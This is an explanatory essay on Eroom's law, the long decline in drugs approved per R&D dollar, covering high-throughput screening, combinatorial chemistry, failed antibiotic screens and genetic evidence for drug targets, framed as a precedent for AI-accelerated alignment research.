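# High-throughput screening and Eroom's law as a precedent for AI-accelerated alignment research

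## What is Eroom's law?

Eroom's law is the observation that new drugs grew steadily more expensive to discover in the second half of the twentieth century, while the tools for discovering them grew faster and cheaper. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, falling roughly a hundredfold in total. Jack Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that over the same period laboratories adopted DNA sequencing, automated compound screening and computer-aided drug design, and that the cost of many such techniques dropped by orders of magnitude. Scannell, a neuroscientist turned drug-industry analyst, coined the name with three co-authors in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the doubling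 of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years.

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. They can now hand experiments to AI agents that run them quickly and cheaply. Drug companies sped up their experiments in a similar way decades ago, but they did not get the results they wanted any faster.

### From target to approved drug

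Most modern drug projects start with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that researchers hope to act on in order to change a disease. The researchers then need a test that shows whether a compound affects the target, and a collection of compounds to test. A compound that shows an effect in the test is called a hit.

Hits are rarely usable as drugs. A hit may bind too weakly, be destroyed by the liver within minutes, or also bind to several proteins that the patient needs. So chemists make variants of it, test those, and use the results to decide what to make next. After enough rounds they have a lead, a compound worth improving in earnest. They then put the lead through further rounds, with tests in cells and animals for toxicity and for how the body absorbs and clears the compound. These rounds produce the clinical candidate, the compound the company will test in people.

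Human trials normally come in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, they give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to get a first indication of whether it helps. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results hold up, the company applies to the FDA for approval.

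Scannell told Pablo Lubroth in a July 2026 interview, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that around 90% of drug projects fail in human trials. Presumably nearly all of those compounds had done well in earlier tests on mice and cell lines. Most projects end before anyone files an application, so the FDA's review accounts for few of the losses. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 39 of them on the first attempt, and sent refusal letters for 18.

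This description makes drug discovery sound like a production line. Scannell complains that much of the writing on research productivity treats it as one, with cycle times to shorten and more units to push through. He regards it as a decision process. The choices that matter most here are which target to pursue, which test to use, and which candidate to advance.

Choosing a target means betting on what causes the disease, or at least on what would relieve it. If the protein has little to do with why patients are ill, even a flawless compound against it will not help them, and the company may not learn this until Phase 2, years after choosing the target.

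In the early 1970s Brian Warrington, a chemist who later co-wrote the 2012 paper, worked with the pharmacologist James Black on drugs that block a histamine receptor involved in producing stomach acid. Scannell recalls that the team did some of its work in live animals, where a single experiment could measure acid production, how the compound moved through the body, and its side effects. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds. A binding test on the isolated receptor would have covered far more compounds but measured only binding.

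Committees usually decide which candidate to advance, and they consider more than data. Scannell told Lubroth about a friend at a mid-sized drug company who prepared slides with detailed maps of the biology for a portfolio committee. Colleagues told the friend to come back with three or four boxes and a couple of arrows, because the board would never approve anything more complicated.

### How the measure works

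The ratio behind Eroom's law is the number of new drugs the FDA approves in a year divided by what the drug and biotechnology industry spends on research and development that year, in inflation-adjusted dollars. The drug count includes both "new molecular entities" (drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market) and new biologics, which are large molecules, such as antibodies, that manufacturers make in living cells. The spending figure covers the many projects that fail as well as the few that succeed.

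A halving every nine years means that

ratio after *t* years = starting ratio × (1/2)^(*t*/9).

At one halving every nine years, sixty years contain about 6.7 halvings, a fall of a little over 100-fold, which matches the figure in Scannell's later accounts. The original paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* by Scannell and colleagues (2012), put the fall at about 80-fold, or a halving every nine and a half years. The data are too rough for this difference to matter. The decline is between 7 and 8 percent per year, small enough to be hidden by the normal variation in approvals.

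Drug approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D fell a hundredfold before 2010 because spending rose while the number of approvals held roughly steady. Munos (2009) went through the roughly 1,200 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950, about 20 a year, and found that companies' output had been essentially constant throughout. Scannell gives a range of 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and says that approvals have roughly doubled since. If approvals hold steady while the ratio falls a hundredfold, total real spending and real spending per drug must both have risen by close to a hundredfold.

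For a long time, the drug industry's profits grew fast enough to cover its rising research spending. In the early 1960s, its net income was about twice what it spent on research. Financial returns stayed high until about 2000, so for about forty years a shareholder looking only at returns would have had little reason to worry. Today the industry as a whole spends more on research than it earns in net income.

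Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes of Eroom's law in 2012: each new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones (the "better than the Beatles" problem); regulators tolerate less and less risk; companies respond to problems by adding money and people; and the industry overestimates how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a compound will work in patients.

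### What the ratio leaves out

The most obvious omission is medical value. A drug that cures a common infection counts the same as one that adds a few weeks of life in a rare cancer. Scannell calls the value of new drugs extremely lumpy, because most offer marginal gains and a handful transform medicine. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate them precisely, partly because doctors take years or decades to work out how best to use a new drug.

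This matters more for the recent figures than for the old ones. Half of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025 had the FDA's designation for rare diseases, which affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Scannell, citing 2020 work by Ringel and colleagues, notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose. So the doubling of approvals since 2010 probably didn't double the number of patients helped, though a new drug can greatly benefit someone whose disease was previously untreatable.

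The standard for approval has also changed over time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective, where before they had only had to show that it was safe. Some of the extra money spent per drug therefore bought better evidence, which the ratio of approvals to spending does not measure.

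A drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy, but the simplest version of the ratio divides this year's approvals by this year's spending. This mismatch barely affects the measured rate of the long decline. If real spending grows by 8 percent a year, which is about what a nine-year doubling implies, dividing approvals by the spending of ten years earlier raises every value of the ratio by a factor of about 2.2 but leaves the halving time at nine years. The delay is a serious problem when the trend changes, because approvals in 2026 largely reflect choices that companies made in the 2010s, so the ratio can't yet reflect much of what companies have done with the AI tools of the past few years.

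The usual count of new drugs comes from the FDA's drug centre, so it excludes the vaccines and the cell and gene therapies that another FDA centre handles. Adding that centre's approvals raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58. The count also omits drugs approved only in other countries. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025, 30 of them only in China.

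None of these gaps looks big enough to explain away a hundredfold fall, though they are good reasons to ignore a change of 10 or 20 percent.

### Where the ratio stands now

The decline stopped around 2010. In the July 2026 interview, Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since then, though his OECD essay describes a modest uptick. In the blog post *Talking About Eroom's Law*, tlint101 recalculated the ratio from FDA counts and industry spending surveys and got about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars for 2012 to 2015, with a small rise from the late 2010s. The ratio seems to have stayed flat since 2010 or perhaps risen slightly.

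Even flat productivity is a real change from the earlier decline. If it had kept halving every nine years from 2010 to 2026, companies would now be getting less than a third as many drugs per dollar as they did in 2010. The reasons the decline stopped have to do with genetics, rare diseases and how companies pick their projects.

The ratio of drug approvals to research spending stayed roughly flat because both roughly doubled. Members of PhRMA, the main US drug-industry lobby, spent $51 billion on research worldwide in 2013 and $102 billion in 2021, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma R&D spending in the US more than doubles in a decade*. However, Endpoints News reported no corresponding rise in approvals. That assessment depends on the years chosen, since the FDA's drug centre approved 50 novel drugs in 2021, 37 in 2022 and 54 in 2023.

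Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports a worse trend. At the 20 large companies it follows, the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by about half over the same period, so general inflation cannot explain the whole increase. Part of the gap between Deloitte's figures and Scannell's flat line may come from the choice of companies. Scannell warns that firms tend to enter samples like this after a run of successes and then drift back towards the average, which makes the sample look worse over time even if the industry as a whole does not.

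For the latest years, the best public spending figures cover only the biggest companies. BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* adds up spending by the 16 largest. *2025 pharma statistics*, from the investment research firm Hardman & Co, covers the top 20 by sales. The 2026 approvals come from Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), which tracks the agency's own list. The ratios in the table are simple divisions, not adjusted for inflation.

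| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel drugs approved (FDA; Laafon for 2026) | 50 | 46 | 57 by 24 November |
| Research spending, 16 largest companies (BioSpace) | $165 billion | $159.1 billion | not yet reported |
| Research spending, top 20 companies (Hardman & Co) | $167 billion | $172 billion | not yet reported |
| Approvals per $1 billion, 16 largest | 0.30 | 0.29 | |
| Approvals per $1 billion, top 20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | |

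These ratios overstate the industry's productivity because the numerator includes drugs from small companies whose spending is left out of the denominator. Using the $201 billion that Hardman & Co report for the 46 largest companies in 2025 lowers that year's ratio to 0.23. Only comparisons within a row are very informative.

The two spending rows differ on whether spending rose or fell in 2025, partly because of accounting. AbbVie's reported research spending fell by 29 percent, but its chief executive told investors that without a $4.48 billion write-down it would have risen by $1 billion. Johnson & Johnson's 2024 total of $17.2 billion includes research on medical devices, as BioSpace's *Undeterred by Political, Economic Headwinds, Pharma Ups R&D Investment in 2024* points out. The IQVIA Institute also reports that research funding was lower in 2025 than in 2024, though still well above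 its pre-pandemic level.

2026 has been an unusually good year for drug approvals. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 46 drugs by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025, and eleven more followed in the next six and a half weeks. The record is 59, from 2018. If the top 20 companies spend about as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, 57 approvals would put the ratio in their row of the table at 0.33, the best of the three years. Even if today's ratio doubled and stayed there for a decade, that would reverse only one of the nearly seven halvings that came before 2010.

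## What did combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening speed up?

Combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening sped up two early steps in drug discovery, making compounds and testing them against a target. Both raised throughput, the number of candidates a laboratory can test per unit of time or money. Scannell and colleagues estimated in 2012 that combinatorial chemistry let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds per year, and that the cost of screening a compound collection against a protein had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Neither technology shortened the animal studies and human trials that follow.

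### How chemists build a combinatorial library

A combinatorial library is a collection of related compounds that chemists make by joining small molecules, called building blocks, in every combination. If there are three sets of 20 building blocks and each compound contains one block from each set, the library has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 compounds. Making them one at a time, with one reaction to attach each block, would take 24,000 reactions.

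The "split-and-pool" method needs only 60 reactions. The chemist divides a batch of tiny plastic beads among 20 flasks and attaches a different first block in each flask, then mixes all the beads, divides them among 20 flasks again, and attaches a different second block in each. After a third round, each bead carries many copies of a single compound, and a large enough batch of beads contains all 8,000 compounds.

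For *k* sets containing *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ blocks,

compounds = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

reactions = *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ

Three sets of 50 building blocks give 125,000 compounds from 150 reactions, and a fourth set raises the total to 6.25 million with only 50 more. Fleeman, LaVoi and colleagues (2015) searched for new antibiotics in 37 libraries of between 10,000 and 750,000 compounds each, and tested the compounds in mixtures to reduce the number of tests.

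A bead holds very little of its compound, and someone has to work out which compound it is. Many companies therefore moved to parallel synthesis, in which a robot makes each compound in its own small well. This produced fewer compounds, but the companies knew which compound was in each well.

The members of a library also tend to resemble one another. In the 8,000-compound example, adding one block to the first set creates 400 new compounds that all contain that block. Waddell warns in workshop slides that the number of compounds in a library is often a poor guide to its chemical diversity, and that almost every library has some significant deficit.

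### How a robotic screen runs

Before a screen can start, biologists need an assay (a test) whose result a machine can read. For an enzyme, they might use a starting material that glows once the enzyme has acted on it, so a compound that blocks the enzyme dims the glow. They then shrink the assay until it works in a drop of liquid in a small well.

A robot puts a different compound in each well of a plastic plate, adds the enzyme and the starting material, waits, and passes the plate to a reader that measures the glow. Some wells on every plate contain no compound, and others contain a known blocker, so the software can compare each result with both extremes. The software flags any compound that dims the glow by more than a set amount. If 32 wells of a 384-well plate hold these controls, a million compounds fill about 2,840 plates. If the plates have 1,536 wells, 128 of them controls, the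 same compounds fill about 710. According to the review *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*, laboratories can now test hundreds of thousands to millions of compounds in days to weeks.

Most hits from this first pass may be false. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a million compounds blocks the enzyme, and that the assay catches 80 percent of these but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. The screen then produces 800 real hits and about 5,000 false ones. According to Waddell's slides, false positives often make up the bulk of the hits, and a screen almost never ranks the real ones correctly by potency (how little of a compound it takes to produce the effect). One reason is that most samples are impure or at the wrong concentration, and some have decomposed completely.

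So researchers retest the hits in stages. *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* describes a screen of about 1.7 million compounds from the drug company GSK (GlaxoSmithKline) against *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The team tested every compound at one concentration and repeated the test on the hits. They then tried a range of concentrations, kept the most potent compounds, and tested those on bacteria from patients in Vietnam. This left 2,269 compounds in seven classes. One of them, tebipenem, was an existing antibiotic.

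### Filtering a library or improving a compound

Before these technologies, chemists made far fewer compounds and learned more from each one. Scannell and colleagues write that a team on a typical older project made about 1,000 compounds in five years and tested each in several assays, often in live animals. James Black worked this way on stomach acid and, earlier, on beta-blockers, which are drugs that slow the heart. Scannell told Lubroth he thinks the beta-blockers were tested on a piece of beating guinea pig heart.

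High-throughput screening encouraged companies to start by filtering instead. They tested every compound in a library they already owned against one isolated protein and kept those that bound most tightly. In a box in the 2012 paper, Scannell and colleagues explain why the best compound in such a library may be a long way from a good drug. A large company library held about a million compounds, but there are at least 10²⁶ possible chemotypes, or basic chemical frameworks. Even if every compound had a different framework, the library would cover at most one in 10²⁰ of them.

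Selecting on potency alone makes this worse. One of the easier ways to make a compound bind more tightly is to make it larger and greasier, but such compounds dissolve poorly and tend to bind to unintended proteins. Scannell told Lubroth that in the early days of target-based discovery, chemists who first optimised for potency produced compounds that were very bad in other respects. He said they could not fix these compounds once more realistic tests exposed the faults, because each small change that fixed one fault made something else worse.

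A rough calculation shows how 1,000 compounds can compete with a million. Suppose a team works in 20 rounds, each time making 50 variants of its current best compound and keeping the best of them. The team makes only 1,000 compounds, but it could have taken 50²⁰ routes, or about 10³⁴. Each round of tests rules out nearly all the remaining routes, so the team never has to make the compounds along them. This works only if the tests are a good guide to which variant is better, and if some series of small improvements leads to a good drug. When chemists have no promising compound to start from, a large and varied library may be the better place to look.

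The contrast is also slightly overstated, because companies went on to improve their screening hits in rounds, much as Black had improved his compounds. But they started from whatever the library contained, and they used a binding test to guide the early rounds.

### GSK's search for new antibiotics

In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, which gave drug companies long lists of bacterial genes to choose targets from. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) reports that GSK and its predecessor companies evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns between 1995 and 2001. The companies looked for genes that many bacteria share and need to survive, and that humans lack.

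The company did a lot of work on its targets before screening. According to Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*, the company used genetic experiments to show that 160 of the genes were essential. Of the 70 campaigns, 67 tested compounds against a single target and three tested them on whole bacteria. Only 16 campaigns produced hits, and only five produced a lead compound.

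Karen Shaw, a biologist at Cubist Pharmaceuticals, reviewed the same record at a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Challenges in Screening* (2014). Shaw said that GSK optimised two of the five leads and took none into human trials. Smaller companies licensed two of the programmes, and compounds derived from them later reached Phase 2, but none had become an approved drug by 2025.

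Other companies did no better. In a talk, Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of research, compared GSK's five leads from 70 screens with Pfizer's four from 62. Both success rates are about 7 percent. Vallance put the industry average across all diseases at 80 percent, which is a rough benchmark but still far higher. AstraZeneca ran 65 campaigns between 2001 and 2010, using both isolated targets and whole bacteria. *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery* (Tommasi, Brown and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers struggled to find compounds with meaningful activity in bacterial cells, especially against drug-resistant Gram-negative species. Bad luck is unlikely to explain why three large companies failed in the same way.

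### Were the compounds or the targets to blame?

Several people involved blame the compounds. Vallance's slides describe good antibacterial targets as plentiful and good leads as hard to find. David Pompliano, who co-wrote GSK's account, gave a talk the same year with the subtitle "It's not about the target" (Pompliano 2007, *Antibacterial discovery*).

According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *A Scientific Roadmap for Antibiotic Discovery* (2016), companies had built their libraries mainly for human targets. Most of the compounds followed Lipinski's rule of five, a rule of thumb for oral drugs that favours small molecules that are not too fat-soluble. Antibiotics that work on Gram-negative bacteria often break this rule. These bacteria have two membranes, and a compound suited to crossing the outer one is often unsuited to crossing the inner one. They also have efflux pumps, proteins that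 pump foreign compounds back out. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, likewise attributes the failure of these screens partly to the difficulty of finding synthetic compounds that can enter bacteria.

Combinatorial chemistry did not help, because chemists had designed its compound libraries for other diseases too. The Pew report points out that a company could hardly justify building a custom library for a single group of diseases, so it screened the libraries it already had.

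Chemists could improve a compound's score in an enzyme test, or its power to kill bacteria, without getting any closer to a safe antibiotic. A compound that blocks an enzyme in a well may never reach that enzyme inside a living bacterium. According to *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*, GSK and AstraZeneca found compounds that bound their targets tightly but had much more trouble getting them to work in whole cells. Shaw also described the opposite error. Compounds that killed bacteria often did so through general toxicity unrelated to the enzyme that the chemists thought they were blocking.

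Hopkins and colleagues argue that companies also chose targets poorly, paying too much attention to biology and too little to whether a drug could bind the protein at all. They estimate that drug-like compounds can act on only about 15 percent of an organism's proteins, and that about 19 percent of genes are individually essential. If the two properties are independent, fewer than 3 percent of proteins have both (0.15 × 0.19 = 0.029).

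This estimate fits GSK's results fairly well. If the company chose essential proteins without regard to whether drugs could bind them, about 15 percent of its 67 targets, or ten, should have been workable. It found hits in 16 campaigns and leads in five. However, the 15 percent figure comes from the drug industry's own screening data, and the libraries behind that data had the same gaps. Screening can't distinguish a protein that no drug can bind from one that just has no match in the library.

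The fact that a gene was essential was also a weaker reason to target its protein than it seemed. Jackson, Czaplewski and Piddock (2018), in *Discovery and development of new antibacterial drugs*, call essentiality the start of target validation, because bacteria can often escape a drug aimed at one protein through a mutation or two. The best antibiotics usually hit several proteins. Penicillin and its relatives must block at least two enzymes in a family of similar ones, and a bacterium can survive the loss of several members of that family. Hopkins and colleagues note that a search for single essential genes therefore missed many targets of antibiotics that already worked. Silver, in *Challenges of Antibacterial Discovery*, blames both the choice of targets and the compound libraries. But resistance can't explain much of GSK's shortage of leads, since most of its campaigns ended before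 anyone had a compound good enough for bacteria to become resistant to.

Screens without a target help to separate the two explanations. GSK's own tests on whole bacteria produced no leads. GARDP, a non-profit that develops antibiotics, made a more careful attempt, which Bradford (2024) describes in *48,015 → 0*. The researchers picked 48,015 compounds from three Japanese companies, most of them chosen by recent rules for what gets into Gram-negative bacteria, and tested them on live, highly drug-resistant strains of two species. They confirmed two hits, neither good enough to become a lead. A bad target cannot explain this result, because the screen had no target, and the test was much more realistic than one on an enzyme in a well. But the two species are among the hardest bacteria to kill, so an easier species might have given more hits.

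Whole-cell screening has worked at least once. Researchers at Johnson & Johnson found bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug the FDA approved in 2012, by testing compounds on live bacteria, and identified its target only afterwards. Bradford cites a review of antibiotics approved since 2000 in which only bedaquiline came from a screen.

The compounds and the tests probably account for most of the missing leads, and the targets for a smaller part. Choosing a library and a test takes as much judgment as choosing a target, so this doesn't excuse the companies' decisions. It's also possible, as Jackson and colleagues note, that researchers have already discovered all the molecules that would make good antibiotics.

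### What the two technologies produced

Combinatorial chemistry on its own has produced very few drugs. Newman and Cragg (2012), in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the 30 Years from 1981 to 2010*, traced the origins of three decades of new drugs and found one from a combinatorial library, the cancer drug sorafenib. Their 2016 update raised the count to two. They also found that chemists had used combinatorial methods very successfully to improve existing compounds.

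Sorafenib needed a lot of ordinary chemistry. Bayer and Onyx were looking for compounds that block Raf, an enzyme that drives cell growth in many cancers. They screened about 200,000 compounds, found a weak blocker, and made about 1,000 variants of it in parallel (Wilhelm, Carter and colleagues, 2006, *Discovery and development of sorafenib*). One of those variants gave the chemists a new direction, and further rounds of work led to the drug, which the FDA approved for kidney cancer in 2005. Sorafenib turned out to block several other enzymes, including receptors that help tumours grow blood vessels, and this probably explains much of its effect in kidney cancer.

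High-throughput screening has a better record. *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* (Macarron, Banks and colleagues, 2011) disputes the claim that screening contributed to the industry's decline. It lists a dozen approved drugs that began as screening hits, including sitagliptin for diabetes (screened in 2000, approved in 2006) and maraviroc for HIV (screened in 1997, approved in 2007). Because these drugs took six and ten years to go from screening to approval, 2000 was too early to judge the technology by its approved drugs.

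In *Where Do Recent Small Molecule Clinical Development Candidates Come From?*, Brown and Boström (2018) examined more recent projects, using 66 clinical candidates described in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*. Known compounds were the starting point for 43 percent, and random high-throughput screening for 29 percent. More than half of the candidates looked very different from their starting compounds. So a project that starts with a mediocre hit can still produce a clinical candidate, although this sample leaves out all the projects that failed to produce one.

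Antibiotics are therefore an unusually bad case for screening. *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery* likewise states that screening chemical libraries has been an efficient way to find drugs that act on human cells but has repeatedly failed for broad-spectrum antibiotics.

This is a good defence of screening as a source of starting points, but it doesn't show that screening made research more productive. Chemists might have found other starting points for many of the same drugs. And if most candidates fail in human trials for reasons a binding test cannot detect, finding more candidates sooner does little to increase the number of drugs per dollar.

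### Single targets or whole cells?

Companies can also screen for an effect on a whole cell, tissue or animal without first choosing which molecule a drug should act on. This approach, called phenotypic screening, usually has lower throughput than target-based screening, and the researchers may not know how a hit works. But a compound has to get into the cell and do something there to count as a hit.

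Swinney and Anthony (2011) made an influential case for the phenotypic approach in *How were new medicines discovered?* They traced the origins of drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008, focusing on first-in-class drugs, which work in a way no earlier drug did. Of the 50 first-in-class small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic approaches, 17 came from target-based ones, and five were versions of natural substances. Among "follower" drugs, which work in the same way as an earlier drug, many more came from target-based approaches than from phenotypic ones. This makes sense, because others had already shown that the target mattered.

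Three years later, Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*. They extended the period to 2013 and found 113 first-in-class drugs, of which 78 came from target-based approaches. Those 78 include 33 biologics, which companies nearly always design around a target. Among small molecules, the target-based lead was narrower, 45 to 33.

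The longer period explains part of the reversal. Companies adopted target-based discovery on a large scale only in the 1980s and 1990s, so many of the drugs it produced reached the market after Swinney and Anthony's cut-off. The two studies also define "phenotypic" differently. Eder and colleagues divided their 33 small molecules into two groups. Twenty-five began with a compound whose effects chemists already knew, and only eight came from testing large numbers of compounds without a target in mind. They count only the second group as phenotypic screening, which by that definition has produced few new drugs. Black's method of improving a known compound in living tissue would fall mostly into the first group.

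Both studies count only successes. Nobody knows how many target-based and phenotypic projects companies started in those years, or how much they spent on each. If most of the money went into target-based projects, as seems likely, those projects could have produced fewer drugs per dollar than the older methods, even though they yielded 45 of the 78 first-in-class small molecules.

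## Did genomics help companies choose better targets?

Genomics, the large-scale study of DNA, eventually helped companies choose better targets, but for its first decade or so it mainly gave them more targets to choose from. The improvement came from comparing the DNA of people with and without a disease, which gives some indication of whether a gene affects the disease in humans. Drugs with this kind of evidence behind their target are roughly two and a half times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as drugs without it, but only a small share of companies' projects have had such evidence.

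### How a target became a gene

In the 1960s, pharmacologists used the effects of drugs to work out that a receptor existed, by a method Scannell described to Lubroth. They took a set of compounds that mimicked or blocked adrenaline and tested them on a range of tissues. If the compounds ranked differently in the heart than in the airways, for example, the researchers inferred that there were at least two kinds of adrenaline receptor, though they didn't know what either was made of.

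Researchers knew about a receptor only if some compound acted on it, so almost every known receptor was one that a drug could reach. They also had some idea of what happened in living tissue when a drug reached it.

By the 1980s and 1990s, "target" had come to mean a single protein made from a single gene. A biologist can learn from a gene's sequence that a protein exists and often which family it belongs to, but not whether any compound can bind the protein or whether a patient would benefit if one did.

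Scannell blames some of the industry's attachment to single targets on "genetic triumphalism", the belief that genetics and molecular biology have won the contest to explain biology. He accepts that the single-target approach may be right for viral infections and for diseases caused by one faulty gene. But many psychiatric drugs bind to many receptors at once, and the pattern of binding has no simple relationship to the effect on the patient. A company that insisted on a single, well-defined target could never have discovered metformin, a widely used diabetes drug whose mechanism is still contested.

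### Promises and warnings in 2001

Scientists published the first drafts of the human genome in February 2001. Around that time, the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive reported predictions that the industry's 500 or so drug targets would grow to between 10,000 and 75,000, and that new laboratory technologies would supply companies with many validated ones. The upper figure looks odd now because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, though one gene can produce several proteins.

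In its press release *Boston Consulting Group Quantifies Benefits of Genomic Technologies for Streamlined Drug Discovery* (2001), the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) put the cost of a new drug at $880 million and predicted that genomics could save up to $300 million and two years. A month later, BCG predicted savings of more than $500 million per drug in the best case if companies also searched for the genes that make people susceptible to disease. But BCG also warned that researchers had found very few such genes for common diseases and that the approach might not work, according to Drug Discovery Online's *Potential for high risks, huge rewards in drug research and development* (2001).

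In an estimate that got less attention, BCG attributed 75 percent of the cost of a drug to failed projects and calculated that dropping just one in ten targets at the start, presumably the worst tenth, could save $200 million per drug. Knowing which targets to avoid would therefore be worth two-thirds as much as the $300 million that BCG expected from genomics tools.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey were more pessimistic. Their report, "The Fruits of Genomics", predicted about five bad years. Joe Dougherty, one of the Lehman analysts, told the trade publication BioWorld that genomics was pushing companies towards novel targets, which are harder to work on than targets someone else has already pursued. The methods for validating these targets were not yet good enough, so many of the drugs would fail in Phase 2, which Dougherty described as "where you find out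 that you didn't quite understand the biology", and costs would rise. He expected things to turn around in 2005. Until then, Lehman and McKinsey argued, better toxicology, chemistry and selection of patients for trials would be worth at least as much as the newer genomics tools.

A spokesman for CuraGen, a genomics company, objected that the report ignored growing computing power, which would let companies sort through the many new targets.

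The report was right that validation would lag behind. According to a Pharmaceutical Executive article from the early 2000s, the number of validated targets had not risen significantly, and companies were having to take on poorly understood ones. Jürgen Drews, a former head of research at Roche, wrote in *Strategic trends in the drug industry* (2003) that the industry had eagerly embraced genomics in the mid-1990s but that its promise had not yet come true. The report's date for the recovery was too optimistic, since the number of drugs per dollar kept falling until about 2010.

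It's harder to check whether Phase 2 failures rose as predicted. Lubroth's summary of the 2012 Eroom's law paper describes clinical success rates as flat for fifty years, but a trend that long could easily hide several bad years. The shift to novel targets also didn't last. In Vivo's *Pharma R&D* reports data from Credit Suisse and Booz & Co. showing that novel targets later made up a smaller share of company pipelines than in 2000. Companies may have returned to targets that others had already proved, which would have limited any rise in failures.

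The expected surge in validated targets did not happen. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, counted only 450 human targets of drugs that had ever reached the market. That count isn't directly comparable with the 500 of 2001, but it is far below 10,000.

### Why more targets did not mean better choices

Suppose a company has a list of 500 targets, and 100 of them are good, meaning that a drug against them would help patients. Sequencing adds 9,500 targets, of which 190 are good. The list now has almost three times as many good targets, but the chance that a randomly chosen one is good has dropped from 20 percent to 2.9 percent. If the company can still afford human trials for only 50 targets and picks them at random, it should expect one or two good ones, compared with ten from the old list.

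Companies don't pick targets at random, so the real loss would be smaller. But to do better than chance, a company needs evidence about individual targets, and a gene sequence provides very little. In his OECD essay, Scannell says there still appear to be plenty of unexploited targets, so a shortage of them probably isn't holding the industry back.

### Genetic variants as natural experiments

Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene, more or less at random. On average, people who inherit a variant that weakens a protein should therefore resemble people who don't, in diet, income and most other respects. If they get less heart disease, the weaker protein is a likely reason. The comparison is a bit like a clinical trial of a drug that partly blocks the protein from birth.

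PCSK9 is the standard example of a drug target supported by human genetics. This protein causes liver cells to destroy their LDL receptors, which remove LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood, so more PCSK9 activity means more cholesterol. Some families inherit overactive versions of the gene, which cause very high cholesterol and coronary artery disease. Other people inherit broken versions and have low cholesterol and much less heart disease. So researchers knew from human evidence that a drug should block PCSK9 before anyone had made one. Two antibodies that do this, evolocumab from Amgen and alirocumab from Regeneron, reached the market in 2015.

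Weaker variants would have pointed to the same target. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common variant near the PCSK9 gene has an effect of 0.068 on the log-odds scale, so each copy changes the odds of coronary artery disease by about 7 percent (*e*^0.068 ≈ 1.07). A drug can have a much larger effect because it can block most of a protein that the variant probably alters only slightly.

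Few targets have evidence this clear, and the review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier. The natural experiment can also mislead, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. *Common pitfalls in drug target Mendelian randomization and how to avoid them* describes how, in the gene *GIPR*, one variant affects the level of a gut hormone and a different variant affects heart disease. Researchers who didn't separate the two could wrongly conclude that the hormone level affects heart disease.

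### How much does genetic support raise the odds?

*The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications* (Nelson, Tipney and colleagues, 2015) gave the first influential estimate of how much genetic evidence helps. The researchers formed about 19,000 pairs, each matching a drug target with the disease the drug was for, and checked whether human genetics linked the target's gene to a similar condition. Among well-studied diseases, 2.0 percent of pairs at the preclinical stage had such support, compared with 8.2 percent of pairs with an approved drug. The share should have stayed about the same if genetic support made no difference. They estimated that choosing genetically supported targets could double the success rate in human trials.

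A drug's success could also lead to genetic evidence for its target, because geneticists may be more likely to study the gene and record a link once the drug has drawn attention to it. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested this by taking Nelson's genetic evidence from 2013 and looking at which projects advanced over the next five years. Evidence from Mendelian diseases, which are caused by a fault in a single gene, still predicted success. Evidence from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which scan the DNA of thousands of people for variants that are more common in those with a disease, did much worse. GWAS evidence had no clear benefit in any of the new data sets, though in the full data it did when the variant probably changed the protein itself.

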